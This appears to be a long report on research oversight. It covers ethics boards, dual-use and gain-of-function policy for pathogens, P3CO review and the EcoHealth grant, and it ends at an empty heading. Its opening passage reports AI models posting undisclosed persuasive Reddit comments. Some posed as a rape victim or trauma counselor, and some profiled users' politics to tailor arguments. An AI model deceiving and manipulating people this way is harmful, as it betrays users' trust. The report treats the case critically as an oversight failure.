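Researchers at the University of Zurich went to an ethics committee about an experiment on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI models to post more than a thousand comments there. The accounts did not disclose that they were AI, and some posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. For some comments, a model first guessed the age, sex and politics of the person it was replying to from their earlier posts. The forum's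 moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

Swiss federal law requires an ethics committee to approve research on diseases and on the workings of the human body. An experiment in persuasion falls outside both categories, so only a faculty committee reviewed it, and that committee's opinion was advisory. The committee told the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules. The researchers ran the experiment without telling the forum's users, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. After the experiment was disclosed, the university reprimanded the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish.

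Facebook's experiment went without ethics review because a private company ran it. The Zurich committee identified the main problems in advance but could not require the researchers to fix them.

### More exemptions and more commercial boards

The 2018 version of the Common Rule, which took effect in 2019, widened the exemptions and ended yearly re-review for many low-risk studies. Min-Fu Tsan of the McGuire Research Institute examined what followed at the 107 to 109 Department of Veterans Affairs facilities that study human subjects. Kusterbeck reports that exempt studies rose by 259% between 2016 and 2024, and protocols needing continuing review fell by 44%.

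Tsan also tracked five measures of protection. Two of them, research without IRB approval and serious unexpected harm from research, did not change. The other three got worse, as researchers more often failed to obtain consent, failed to obtain permission to use health records, or continued after a board's approval had lapsed. He concludes that the revision appeared to weaken protection. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison has no control group and the period includes the pandemic. The lack of a rise in serious harm, arguably the most important measure, could be used to defend exemptions, although boards may be less likely to learn of problems in exempt studies.

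This counts as trigger erosion only if the newly exempt studies were dangerous. Regulators assumed they were not. That is plausible for surveys but less so for studies of identifiable medical records, which can harm patients through a loss of privacy they may never discover.

The US health department (HHS) is considering more exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities", according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The journalist Avi Blizovsky notes in *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research* (2026) that the department accepts that some studies would receive less oversight. As of October 2026, the department had not published the text of the new exemptions or settled who would decide whether a study qualified.

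Much of the review that remains has moved to independent commercial boards. They make up only 2% of all boards, but their share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. This is partly because they are faster, and partly because the government now expects many multi-site studies to use a single IRB, a role in which independent boards have more experience. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, grew by absorbing other boards and now dominate the market.

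There is little evidence that boards funded by fees are more lenient because they fear offending their customers. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) argued that private-equity ownership worsens both conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. FDA inspectors found serious violations at 7% of the independent boards they inspected, against 4% of inspections overall. GAO's test with a fake device is also inconclusive, because the two boards that were not fooled were independent too. University boards also have a conflict of interest, because their institutions want the grants. A more concrete problem was that the FDA inspected disproportionately few independent boards. In 2024 the agency found that these boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. GAO reports that the agency now plans to inspect each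 of them at least every five years.

### Too much review, or too little?

Many researchers have the opposite complaint, that IRBs delay harmless work without making anyone safer. In their best-known example, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues had intensive care units in Michigan follow a checklist of simple steps, such as washing hands, before inserting catheters, and bloodstream infections fell sharply. In 2007 OHRP decided that the project was human-subjects research and lacked the required review. Data collection stopped until the office allowed it to resume early the next year. The project needed review even though the checklist covered only accepted hygiene, whereas an experiment on the moods of 689,003 people needed none.

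Delays in review can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new treatment will eventually save 1,000 lives a year. If its trial waits eighteen weeks for approval instead of three, and the lost time is never made up, about 290 more people will die. Most trials do not lead to such a treatment, and the holdup is often something other than review. But a board may be investigated if someone dies in a trial it approved, while nobody blames it for patients who die waiting, so boards have good reason to be too cautious. GAO also found articles suggesting that university boards are slow partly because they try to improve a study's design, when their job is to judge whether it will harm people.

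Defenders of IRBs answer that most of the benefit comes before the board meets. A researcher who knows that a board will ask for animal data gathers the data first, and one who expects a refusal doesn't apply. This is the deterrence of Regime C, and it would explain why boards so rarely refuse a study. GAO's operation gives the idea some support, because two boards stopped an incompetent applicant with ordinary questions, and a real company that expected those questions would have had to prepare for them or stay away. But the operation also shows that deterrence is fragile when applicants can choose their board, because a company with something to hide could have gone straight to Coast.

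Neither side has measured the effect it relies on. In 2023 GAO suggested some ways to measure it, including routinely sending boards mock protocols, as GAO had done in its own undercover test. The health department consulted its advisory committee on human research and held public meetings. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although the department had adopted no new measure. The administration disbanded the advisory committee in the spring of 2025, according to Public Citizen.

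## Can a list of agents and experiments find the dangerous work?

Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not consider the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, so someone else has to ask whether the results could help a person do harm. In 2011, two bird flu studies reached that kind of review only when the scientists were ready to publish.

### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed nearly 60% of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections since 2003. It had not caused a pandemic because it does not pass easily from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the standard animal model for human flu. The researchers hoped to learn which mutations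 in wild viruses should cause alarm.

Fauci (2012) described the oversight of this work to the Senate in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. His institute at NIH had paid for both projects. Outside scientists judge such proposals on merit, NIH staff read yearly progress reports, and inspectors had visited both laboratories several times and found them in compliance. These checks concern good science and safe laboratories. The question of misuse came up after Kawaoka sent his manuscript to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. NIH staff who knew of the results then referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee that advises the government.

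In November 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. In *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a talk to NIH's advisers, Patterson (2012) called this an "unprecedented recommendation for an unprecedented scenario". The journals agreed to consider withholding those details if the government found a way to get the full papers to the people who needed them. On 20 January 2012 the leading H5N1 researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on the most disputed experiments, which they later extended to about a year. Unlike the scientists of 1974, who had asked colleagues to hold off before the worrying experiments took place, the flu researchers paused after theirs had succeeded.

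On 30 March 2012 the board changed its mind and voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It also voted 12 to 6 to support communicating Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, but not in the form he had then written. Since November the board had received new data, unpublished information about the spread of H5N1 and a classified security briefing. Fouchier had also made clear that his virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. According to Fauci, the board concluded that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance.

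So the reversal had real evidence behind it, although outsiders cannot assess the classified part and a third of the voting members remained unpersuaded about Fouchier's paper. Other specialists were also unpersuaded, including Inglesby (2012), a biosecurity expert who told the same Senate hearing that he had opposed publication.

The board also had poor options by then. The viruses already existed, and the government had no system for sharing a restricted version of the papers. The board was still asking for one on the day it reversed itself. Reviewers at the proposal stage could have asked for a safer design.

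### Two lists and a judgement

The US government issued its first policy on DURC on 29 March 2012, the day before the board's second vote. It told federal agencies to use three questions to look for such work among the projects they funded or conducted.

1. Does the research involve any of 15 listed agents and toxins? The list includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu.
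2. Does it produce, aim to produce, or seem reasonably likely to produce any of seven effects? These are making the agent more harmful, defeating immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification, resisting treatment or escaping detection, making the agent more stable or easier to spread, changing what it can infect, making a population more susceptible to it, and recreating a listed agent that has died out.
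3. Could someone directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences?

Research is DURC only if it meets all three conditions. The ferret studies would have met the first two at the proposal stage, which is unsurprising because officials wrote the policy during the dispute over those studies.

The question about misuse is almost entirely a matter of opinion, unlike the nearly factual question about agents. Patterson warned that deciding whether a project is DURC is "more of a judgment call" than decisions about animal research, human subjects or recombinant DNA, and that scientists are not trained to assess misuse. This is discouraging, because the animal research committees in Plous and Herzog's study agreed poorly with one another.

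A second policy, in September 2014, gave research institutions a larger role. UCCS's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a university guide to the rules, explains that investigators had to identify any of their work that directly involved an unweakened form of a listed agent. That work then had to be assessed against the seven effects. A review entity at each institution, which could be its existing biosafety committee, oversaw the process. If a project counted as DURC, NIH's *Policy on Mitigating Risks of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* required a risk mitigation plan. The plan might call for changes to the experiment, added security, monitoring for further worrying results or, in rare cases, limits on publication.

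Investigators had to identify their own work, but the agent list made this less risky than usual. A laboratory that grows Ebola virus almost certainly knows it, and must also register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. An auditor could compare the two sets of records. The later questions could not be checked this way. In 2012, biosafety staff at Duke University concluded that investigators were "not fully ready" to identify or manage dual-use research themselves, according to slides posted by the university association COGR.

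### How much did the lists catch?

NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. Many projects last several years, so adding the yearly figures would count them more than once. The figures also reflect only whether the work involved a listed agent, so they measure how many projects entered the process, not how many turned out to be worrying.

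The government has better numbers, but they are in unpublished reports that the 2012 policy required agencies to send to the president's homeland security adviser. These reports give the number of projects that used a listed agent, the number likely to produce a listed effect, and the number that were DURC. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how many of NIH's projects reviewers judged to be DURC, or what the reviewers changed as a result. Two smaller funders within the department, the FDA and the preparedness office ASPR, said that as of December 2024 they had funded no DURC.

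Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is how to make pathogens more dangerous, but publishing the number of reviews reveals very little. The Federal Select Agent Program already publishes how many restricted experiments it reviews each year, and how many it approves or denies. GAO recommended that the health department publish similar information about its own risk reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

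### What the lists missed

In 2017 the public learned that a team at the University of Alberta, led by the virologist David Evans, had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the work would make smallpox easier to recreate.

Recreating an extinct agent is one of the seven effects in the US policies, but the policies cover it only if the agent is one of the 15. That list includes smallpox but not horsepox. The Alberta project was in Canada and had private funding, so the US policies would not have applied to it anyway. But a federally funded laboratory in the United States could have answered no to the question about agents and done the same experiment without a DURC review, though ordinary biosafety rules would still have applied.

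The list had no coronavirus either, although SARS had killed about one in ten people known to have been infected in 2003. Officials filled such gaps piecemeal. They named the SARS and MERS coronaviruses in the pause on funding some gain-of-function research that began in October 2014, and by 2024 the health department was keeping separate inventories of research on MERS and on another strain of bird flu.

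Scientists can also deliberately choose work that a list doesn't cover. The rules should sometimes encourage this, since a researcher who switches to a weakened strain to avoid the paperwork has probably made the work safer. Switching to an equally dangerous but unlisted relative of the agent doesn't reduce the risk, yet the record of reviews would look the same in both cases.

### A replacement that was itself replaced

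In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that combined a list with a definition. Category 1 updated DURC and, as UCOP's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* shows, still depended on listed agents. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and was defined by what an experiment could reasonably be expected to produce. In *Dual Use of Research of Concern*, the University of Louisville told investigators to identify and disclose both kinds of work when they applied for funding and throughout the project.

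The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had spent a year preparing for it. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy. Accounts differ on whether the policy ever applied. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, write that the order rescinded it, while the University of Utah's *Dual Use Research of Concern Policy and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) treats it as in force from 6 May.

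The order also broadly defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required agencies to suspend funding for it until a new policy was ready. On 7 May, NIH stopped considering new awards for such work, and in June it announced that it would suspend existing ones. It suspended 40 projects in July.

*The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the suspension of bacterial and fungal projects that posed little risk to the public. About half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese magazine *Science and Technology Review* (2026). Almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce opponent of this research, accused NIH's virology staff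 of failing to report dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu. Ebright is on one side of a bitter dispute, and a sincere disagreement over what the definition meant could also have produced the gap. In either case, a definition that many officials had to interpret seems to have caught much of the wrong work.

The White House missed the order's 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy by more than ten months. It also missed an August deadline for revising the rules on synthetic DNA. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Britschgi that he saw no practical reason for the delay. In the discussions he attended, officials mostly disagreed about how much the public should see and whether agencies could obtain waivers.

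### The 2026 policy

The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July and released it on 28 July. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome can get federal funding only after a new Independent Third-Party Review Body has considered whether the ban covers it.

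Only the list of agents has gone, although the drafters describe the change as a shift from lists to risk. The seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects of 2012, but they now apply to any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food or equipment. The drafters also removed the exception for work that defeats a vaccine but has a clinical or agricultural justification. In a footnote, they instead ask for the benefits of medical countermeasures to be weighed against the possible harm.

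| | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 on a list | A list for DURC, a definition for enhanced pathogens | Any harmful biological agent |
| Who checks first | Investigator | Investigator | Investigator, in a signed statement |
| Who reviews | Institution and funding agency | Institution and funding agency, with department review for enhanced pathogens | Institution, then one federal body |
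| Main consequence | Risk mitigation plan | Risk mitigation plan | Plan, or a ban on federal funding |

Before applying for federal money, an investigator must decide whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the answer in writing. If it might be either, the investigator and the institution's review entity do an initial risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and review entity then write a full assessment and a mitigation plan for the new body, which should respond within 90 days where practicable. The body makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. Emergencies and matters critical to national security have a faster route of 30 days or less.

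The new policy therefore still relies on self-identification, as Cobb (2026) also notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, but it changes the incentives. Investigators who fail to recognize and report dangerous gain-of-function results in their own work can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Under the older policies, investigators who flagged a project faced delay and paperwork, while those who stayed silent risked little. The new body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which investigators say their work is not covered. If five such statements were wrong, a random audit of 25% would include at least one of them about 76% of the time. But the policy sets no minimum audit rate, and the auditors would still have to recognize the mistake.

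The body is less independent than its name implies. The agencies that fund the research set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. But its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it has to publish their names and an annual account of its recommendations, neither of which the DURC policies required.

Much of this review system did not exist when the policy was issued. Counting from the policy's date, agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities and appoint a contact person. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept all the flagged projects on hold until the guidance and the body were in place. By then, some of them had been suspended for a year, and no body existed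 that could clear them.

Horsepox would now meet the definition, but the ban applies only to federally funded work, and the drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work requires new legislation. Until then, institutions that receive federal research funds must report any such work that others pay for. The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern, but it does cover plans to make an agent designed on a computer.

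### What scientists object to

The American Society for Microbiology complained that the banned categories are broad and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. Its members have careers at stake, but it is still unsettled how much the research helps. GAO interviewed eight experts on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge, but the group split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. The horsepox work is an example of such a gap, though this committee could not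 have stopped it.

The complaint about wording is harder to dismiss because some people who want stricter rules share it, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford University epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter oversight, told *Science and Technology Review* that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. But ASPR's summary describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones.

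Lipsitch seems to be right. A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome makes a project ineligible for funding, while a "non-trivial likelihood" only sends it to review. The policy gives no figure for either term and no example of a project that meets each one. The decision also depends on how bad the consequences for society might be and, because of the footnote, on how useful the work is. So two sensible reviewers could agree on all the biology and still disagree about whether a project is ineligible.

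### Lists or judgement?

The best evidence on how people apply such wording comes from a two-day workshop in October 2024, where Gillum and colleagues asked 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers about the 2024 policy. Participants supported its aims but struggled to say what it covered, and they expected institutions to interpret the same words differently. One asked how anyone should define "reasonably", and another pointed out that researchers alter the host range of fairly ordinary laboratory organisms "all the time". Several asked for real cases showing which experiments had caused concern and why. One participant had asked White House staff for promised guidance on a related policy on synthetic DNA. The staff declined to give any and asked to hear what the universities ended up doing.

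The participants had accepted invitations to discuss the policy's difficulties, and they were describing problems they expected, because it had not yet taken effect. They would also have had to do the extra work. But they are the people who have to apply these rules, and the 2026 definition is at least as open-ended as the one that confused them. They did not simply want the list back. One worried that with a list, "things that are outside the list are now automatically okay".

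An agent list also reduces false alarms. Suppose scientists submit 10,000 proposals a year, of which 20 are dangerous. The list covers 250 proposals, including 12 of the dangerous ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous proposals they check and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Proposals checked | Dangerous ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent list | 250 | 11 | 12 |
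| Without it | 10,000 | 18 | 499 |

Dropping the list catches seven more dangerous proposals and sends 487 more harmless ones to review, or about 70 for each extra catch. If those seven could start a pandemic, the extra reviews are probably worthwhile. But each false alarm sets a scientist back months, and reviewers with 517 files will read them less carefully than reviewers with 23. They may start approving almost everything, or researchers may abandon useful work to avoid review. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science and Technology Review* that the 2026 policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

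A better design would probably keep the list as a minimum and add judgement. Work with a listed agent would always go to review, whatever the investigator thought, and a broader definition would cover cases like horsepox. The 2024 policy had roughly this structure, and its critics mainly objected to vague terms and missing guidance, which officials could have fixed. In 2012, Duke's biosafety staff were already going beyond the federal list by looking at all of the university's recombinant DNA work as well as its riskiest pathogen research.

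Judgement becomes more consistent when people can see how others have judged. The new body's annual reports could provide the worked examples that biosafety officers asked for, if the reports describe the experiments in general terms and explain why each was or was not acceptable. If the reports only counted recommendations, each university would have to guess which experiments are acceptable.

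## What did the gain-of-function pause and the federal review after it stop?

P3CO review began in 2017 and grew out of a pause on federal funding that lasted more than three years. It relied on officials to judge what an experiment was likely to produce, not on a list of agents. In about seven years the reviewers received four projects and changed or refused something in every one, but they may not have received all the projects they should have.

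### The pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most of it carries no unusual risk. Gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses had worried officials since the ferret studies, but accidents with other pathogens prompted them to act. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing the bacteria were dead. In July, FDA researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room.

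On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Scientists could continue testing natural viruses unless the tests were likely to have either effect (U.S. Government, 2014).

The pause was partly voluntary. The government stopped existing work under federal contracts but only asked scientists with existing grants or private funding to stop, according to questions and answers it issued a month later (U.S. Government, 2014). Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported at the time that many researchers were unsure how to proceed.

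NIH began with 18 projects that the pause might affect. It sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In the letters, NIH asked the lead investigators to assess whether the pause applied to their work, and it then went through the experiments with them. So even this emergency measure started with researchers assessing their own work, although NIH settled unclear cases.

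Accounts differ on how many projects were exempted from the pause. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) reports seven of 18. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, said when the pause ended that it had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them, on flu or MERS, had received exceptions. The larger figures are probably later ones, since NIH had warned that its first count might change. The exempted share was 39% by the smaller count and 48% by the larger.

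The rules allowed an exception only if the head of the funding agency determined in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". None of these accounts gives the reasons for any individual exception. All ten projects may have been urgent, or agency heads may have thought some were harmless and used the only exception available.

Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, with six months for advice and three for writing a policy, but it lasted 38 months. In May 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the committee that had ruled on the ferret papers, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department published its P3CO framework on 19 December. NIH lifted the pause the same day, in its *Notice Announcing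 the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The White House had said in 2014 that the pause would end once a new policy was adopted, so lifting it did not require anyone to show that the experiments were safe.

The new trigger covered more pathogens than the old one but set a stricter test. The pause applied to experiments that would make a flu virus either more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. P3CO review could cover any pathogen, but only if it was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Some flu experiments that the pause had caught would therefore not qualify for review. This isn't clearly trigger erosion, because the advisory board had spent more than a year and a half on the question and had recommended a definition of this kind.

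Few of the paused projects went on to the new review. When the pause ended, only "a handful" of flu and MERS studies still awaited a decision, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Only two of the projects that later reached P3CO review are known to have come from the pause. If 10 of the 21 paused projects had exceptions, the remaining nine or so ended, changed or fell outside the new definition.

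### Who decided what

P3CO review had four steps, which GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) sets out.

1. The funding agency screened proposals that ordinary peer reviewers had already found scientifically sound. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that pays for most research of this kind, staff passed doubtful cases to an internal committee. NIAID told them to "err on the side of inclusion".
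2. The agency decided whether it could reasonably anticipate that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it had to refer the project to the health department.
3. A departmental group judged the project against eight criteria. These included whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could cope with an accident, and whether a safer method would answer the same question equally well. The group could call the project acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable with changes.
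4. The agency made the final decision and reported it to the department and the White House.

The agency considering whether to fund the work therefore controlled both whether it was sent for review and what happened after the review. Health department officials told GAO that, while the White House was drafting its guidance, the National Security Council had determined that only the funding agency had the authority to award money and attach conditions.

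### The four referrals

All four projects came from NIAID. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the health department's own account, gives the outcomes.

| Referred | Project | Departmental group's verdict | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable, with changes | Released the money in 2019, with the changes as conditions |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable, with changes | Released the money in 2019, with the changes as conditions |
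| 2019 | Research centers for influenza | Enhanced-pathogen part not acceptable as proposed | Funded the rest of the project only |
| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen part not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The two 2018 projects had passed peer review in 2013. When the pause began, their funding went to other research within the same awards, and the disputed experiments were on hold for more than four years. This is good evidence that, for these two projects at least, the disputed work did not go ahead before the review.

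The group found that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well, but it recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. GAO compared the recommendations with the terms of the two awards and found they matched. Its only example is extra reporting requirements, which might help officials notice trouble early but do less to make an experiment safe than a weaker virus or a different design would.

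ASPR reports that the review group found the enhanced-pathogen research in one project unacceptable as proposed, but many people think reviewers saw three projects and approved all three. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2022 that three projects "have been reviewed and approved". GAO gave a similar account two months later, reporting that the group had found this project, the third, acceptable with additional measures to reduce the risk, and that NIH funded it after a revision removed the enhanced-pathogen research.

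Several things could explain the mistake. Both earlier accounts came out before the 2024 referral. The third project did receive federal money, so anyone counting awards would have taken it for an approval. "Acceptable if you change it" and "not acceptable as proposed" can also describe nearly the same decision. The department did not publish proposals it declined to fund, so the public record consisted mainly of approvals.

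ASPR coordinated the reviews, so it should know what the group decided, but it also has an interest in making the reviews look strict. The group's written recommendation would settle this, but the department hasn't published it. All three accounts agree on the most important point, that the enhanced-pathogen part of the 2019 project did not get the money.

So none of the four projects went through unchanged, and two lost their most dangerous part. Four cases are not many, and a group that approved half of its projects without changes would still have about a 6% chance of changing or refusing all of the first four. But the record is hard to reconcile with a group that routinely approved projects as submitted.

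### What does "reasonably anticipated" mean?

The framework set no standard for "reasonably anticipated", which mattered because the departmental group could review only what an agency sent it. One expert told GAO that some people could read the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. The framework referred readers to the advisory board's 2016 report for examples, but GAO found that the examples only repeated the definition.

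Suppose scientists propose 20 experiments, each with a 10% chance of producing an enhanced pandemic pathogen. An official who reads the phrase as "more likely than not" will refer none of them. Yet if the chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will produce such a pathogen. An official who refers anything with at least a 5% chance will send all 20 to review, and both officials could claim to be following the rule.

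Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. Health department and CDC officials accepted that the wording was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined and adequate. GAO pointed out that NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance on when to refer a project, which suggests that its staff needed some. GAO recommended that the department and its funding agencies write a standard. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. The July 2026 policy has since replaced the framework.

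### A grant that never reached the reviewers

In May 2014 NIAID awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The best guide to what followed is the HHS Office of Inspector General's 2023 audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*. Its chronology shows how officials applied the trigger to a doubtful case, though the auditors did not judge the science or whether NIAID should have referred the grant.

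On 13 May 2016 EcoHealth submitted its second-year progress report, which described chimeric viruses (viruses that combine parts of different viruses) and proposed further experiments with them. Two weeks later the NIAID staff in charge of the grant, who to their credit had spotted the problem without help, wrote that the research might fall under the pause and asked EcoHealth to explain whether it did. EcoHealth replied that its partners in Wuhan had already built two of the chimeras in September 2015, eleven months into the pause, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

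EcoHealth answered on 8 June that its MERS-like viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease. For the SARS-like ones, its president, Peter Daszak, noted that nobody had shown the main virus to infect people, and cited a 2015 study as evidence that the chimeras should be no more harmful. He also cited a study published three months earlier, but did not mention its conclusion that this group of viruses could infect humans directly and might spread among them to a limited extent. EcoHealth offered to stop work and tell NIAID if any of the new viruses grew much faster than expected.

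U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of this research, sued NIH for the emails that followed. The program officer summarized Daszak's assurances for more than a dozen colleagues and asked if they had concerns. One branch chief replied that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought that the MERS-like experiments had more potential for gain of function, but that Daszak had "all the right stoppages in place". Several others wrote that they had no concerns.

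One official kept asking questions, including whether the Wuhan laboratory needed separate approval. Another wondered whether a chimera containing a SARS gene should come under the Federal Select Agent Program, but decided that a single gene "should be OK" if it was not the sole cause of disease. According to U.S. Right to Know, nobody checked with the CDC, which helps run that program.

On 7 July 2016 NIAID told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply. Two years later it reviewed the grant again under the P3CO framework and decided not to refer it. NIH officials later gave GAO two reasons: nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected humans, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and staff did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to people. Others have defended the decision by arguing that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the chimeras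 had gained no new function. Richard Ebright, who has also criticized NIH's virology staff, told U.S. Right to Know that it was a clear violation of the pause.

The defenders have a reasonable case on the wording, but that wording made well-known threats easier to refer for review than unknown ones. NIH officials told GAO that there was little data on how harmful or transmissible these new viruses were. Under P3CO, that lack of data counted against review, because officials could not say that an unstudied virus was likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent. The three referred projects whose subjects are public all involved influenza.

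### The tenfold limit

NIAID let the work go ahead but wrote EcoHealth's offer into the terms of the award. By the fifth year, EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately if a virus grew more than one log (ten times) beyond the natural strain. The research might then need P3CO review after all.

This second trigger was a numerical threshold applied to experimental results, so nobody had to argue about what was reasonable to anticipate. But it could prevent only further experiments, because the virus already existed by the time anyone measured its growth. It also depended on a laboratory in Wuhan telling a nonprofit in New York, which would then tell NIAID.

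The report on the fifth year was due by the end of September 2019, but EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021. Health department rules required NIH to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but the auditors found no sign that it did so until July 2021. When NIH staff read the report, they concluded that a virus had grown beyond the limit and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately. If the report had come on time, NIH would have had about seven months to respond before it first terminated the grant, in April 2020.

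EcoHealth disputes nearly all of this. It says it uploaded the report in July 2019 and that NIH's system then locked it out. The auditors found a draft from that month but no evidence of the technical problem. EcoHealth also says NIH misread the experiment, and that it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, submitted on time in 2018. NIH couldn't tell whether the two experiments were the same. It asked for the original laboratory notebooks, and EcoHealth passed the request to the Wuhan institute, which did not supply them.

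The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report does not count as immediate notification. They also found that NIH had never defined how or how soon EcoHealth should notify it. They concluded that NIH had "missed opportunities to more effectively monitor research". The health department suspended EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and barred it from federal money in 2025.

On 30 April 2020 NIAID staff noticed a possible enhanced pathogen in another EcoHealth proposal, this one for work in Southeast Asia. They asked EcoHealth about it the next day, had an answer on 5 May, and decided on 7 May that no further action was necessary. They noted that the decision might change, and again added a condition that EcoHealth must stop if certain results appeared. They did not send the proposal to NIAID's own committee or to the department. This seems inconsistent with the instruction to err on the side of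 inclusion. The auditors recommended that NIH check whether staff were following that instruction, and NIH agreed.

None of this settles where COVID-19 came from. NIH does not believe that the experiments in these reports have any connection with SARS-CoV-2, and U.S. Right to Know accepts that the viruses involved were too genetically different to have produced it. The dispute over the pandemic's origin is about other evidence, and the grant would be an equally good test of the review trigger if the pandemic had never happened.

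### Who has to be told?

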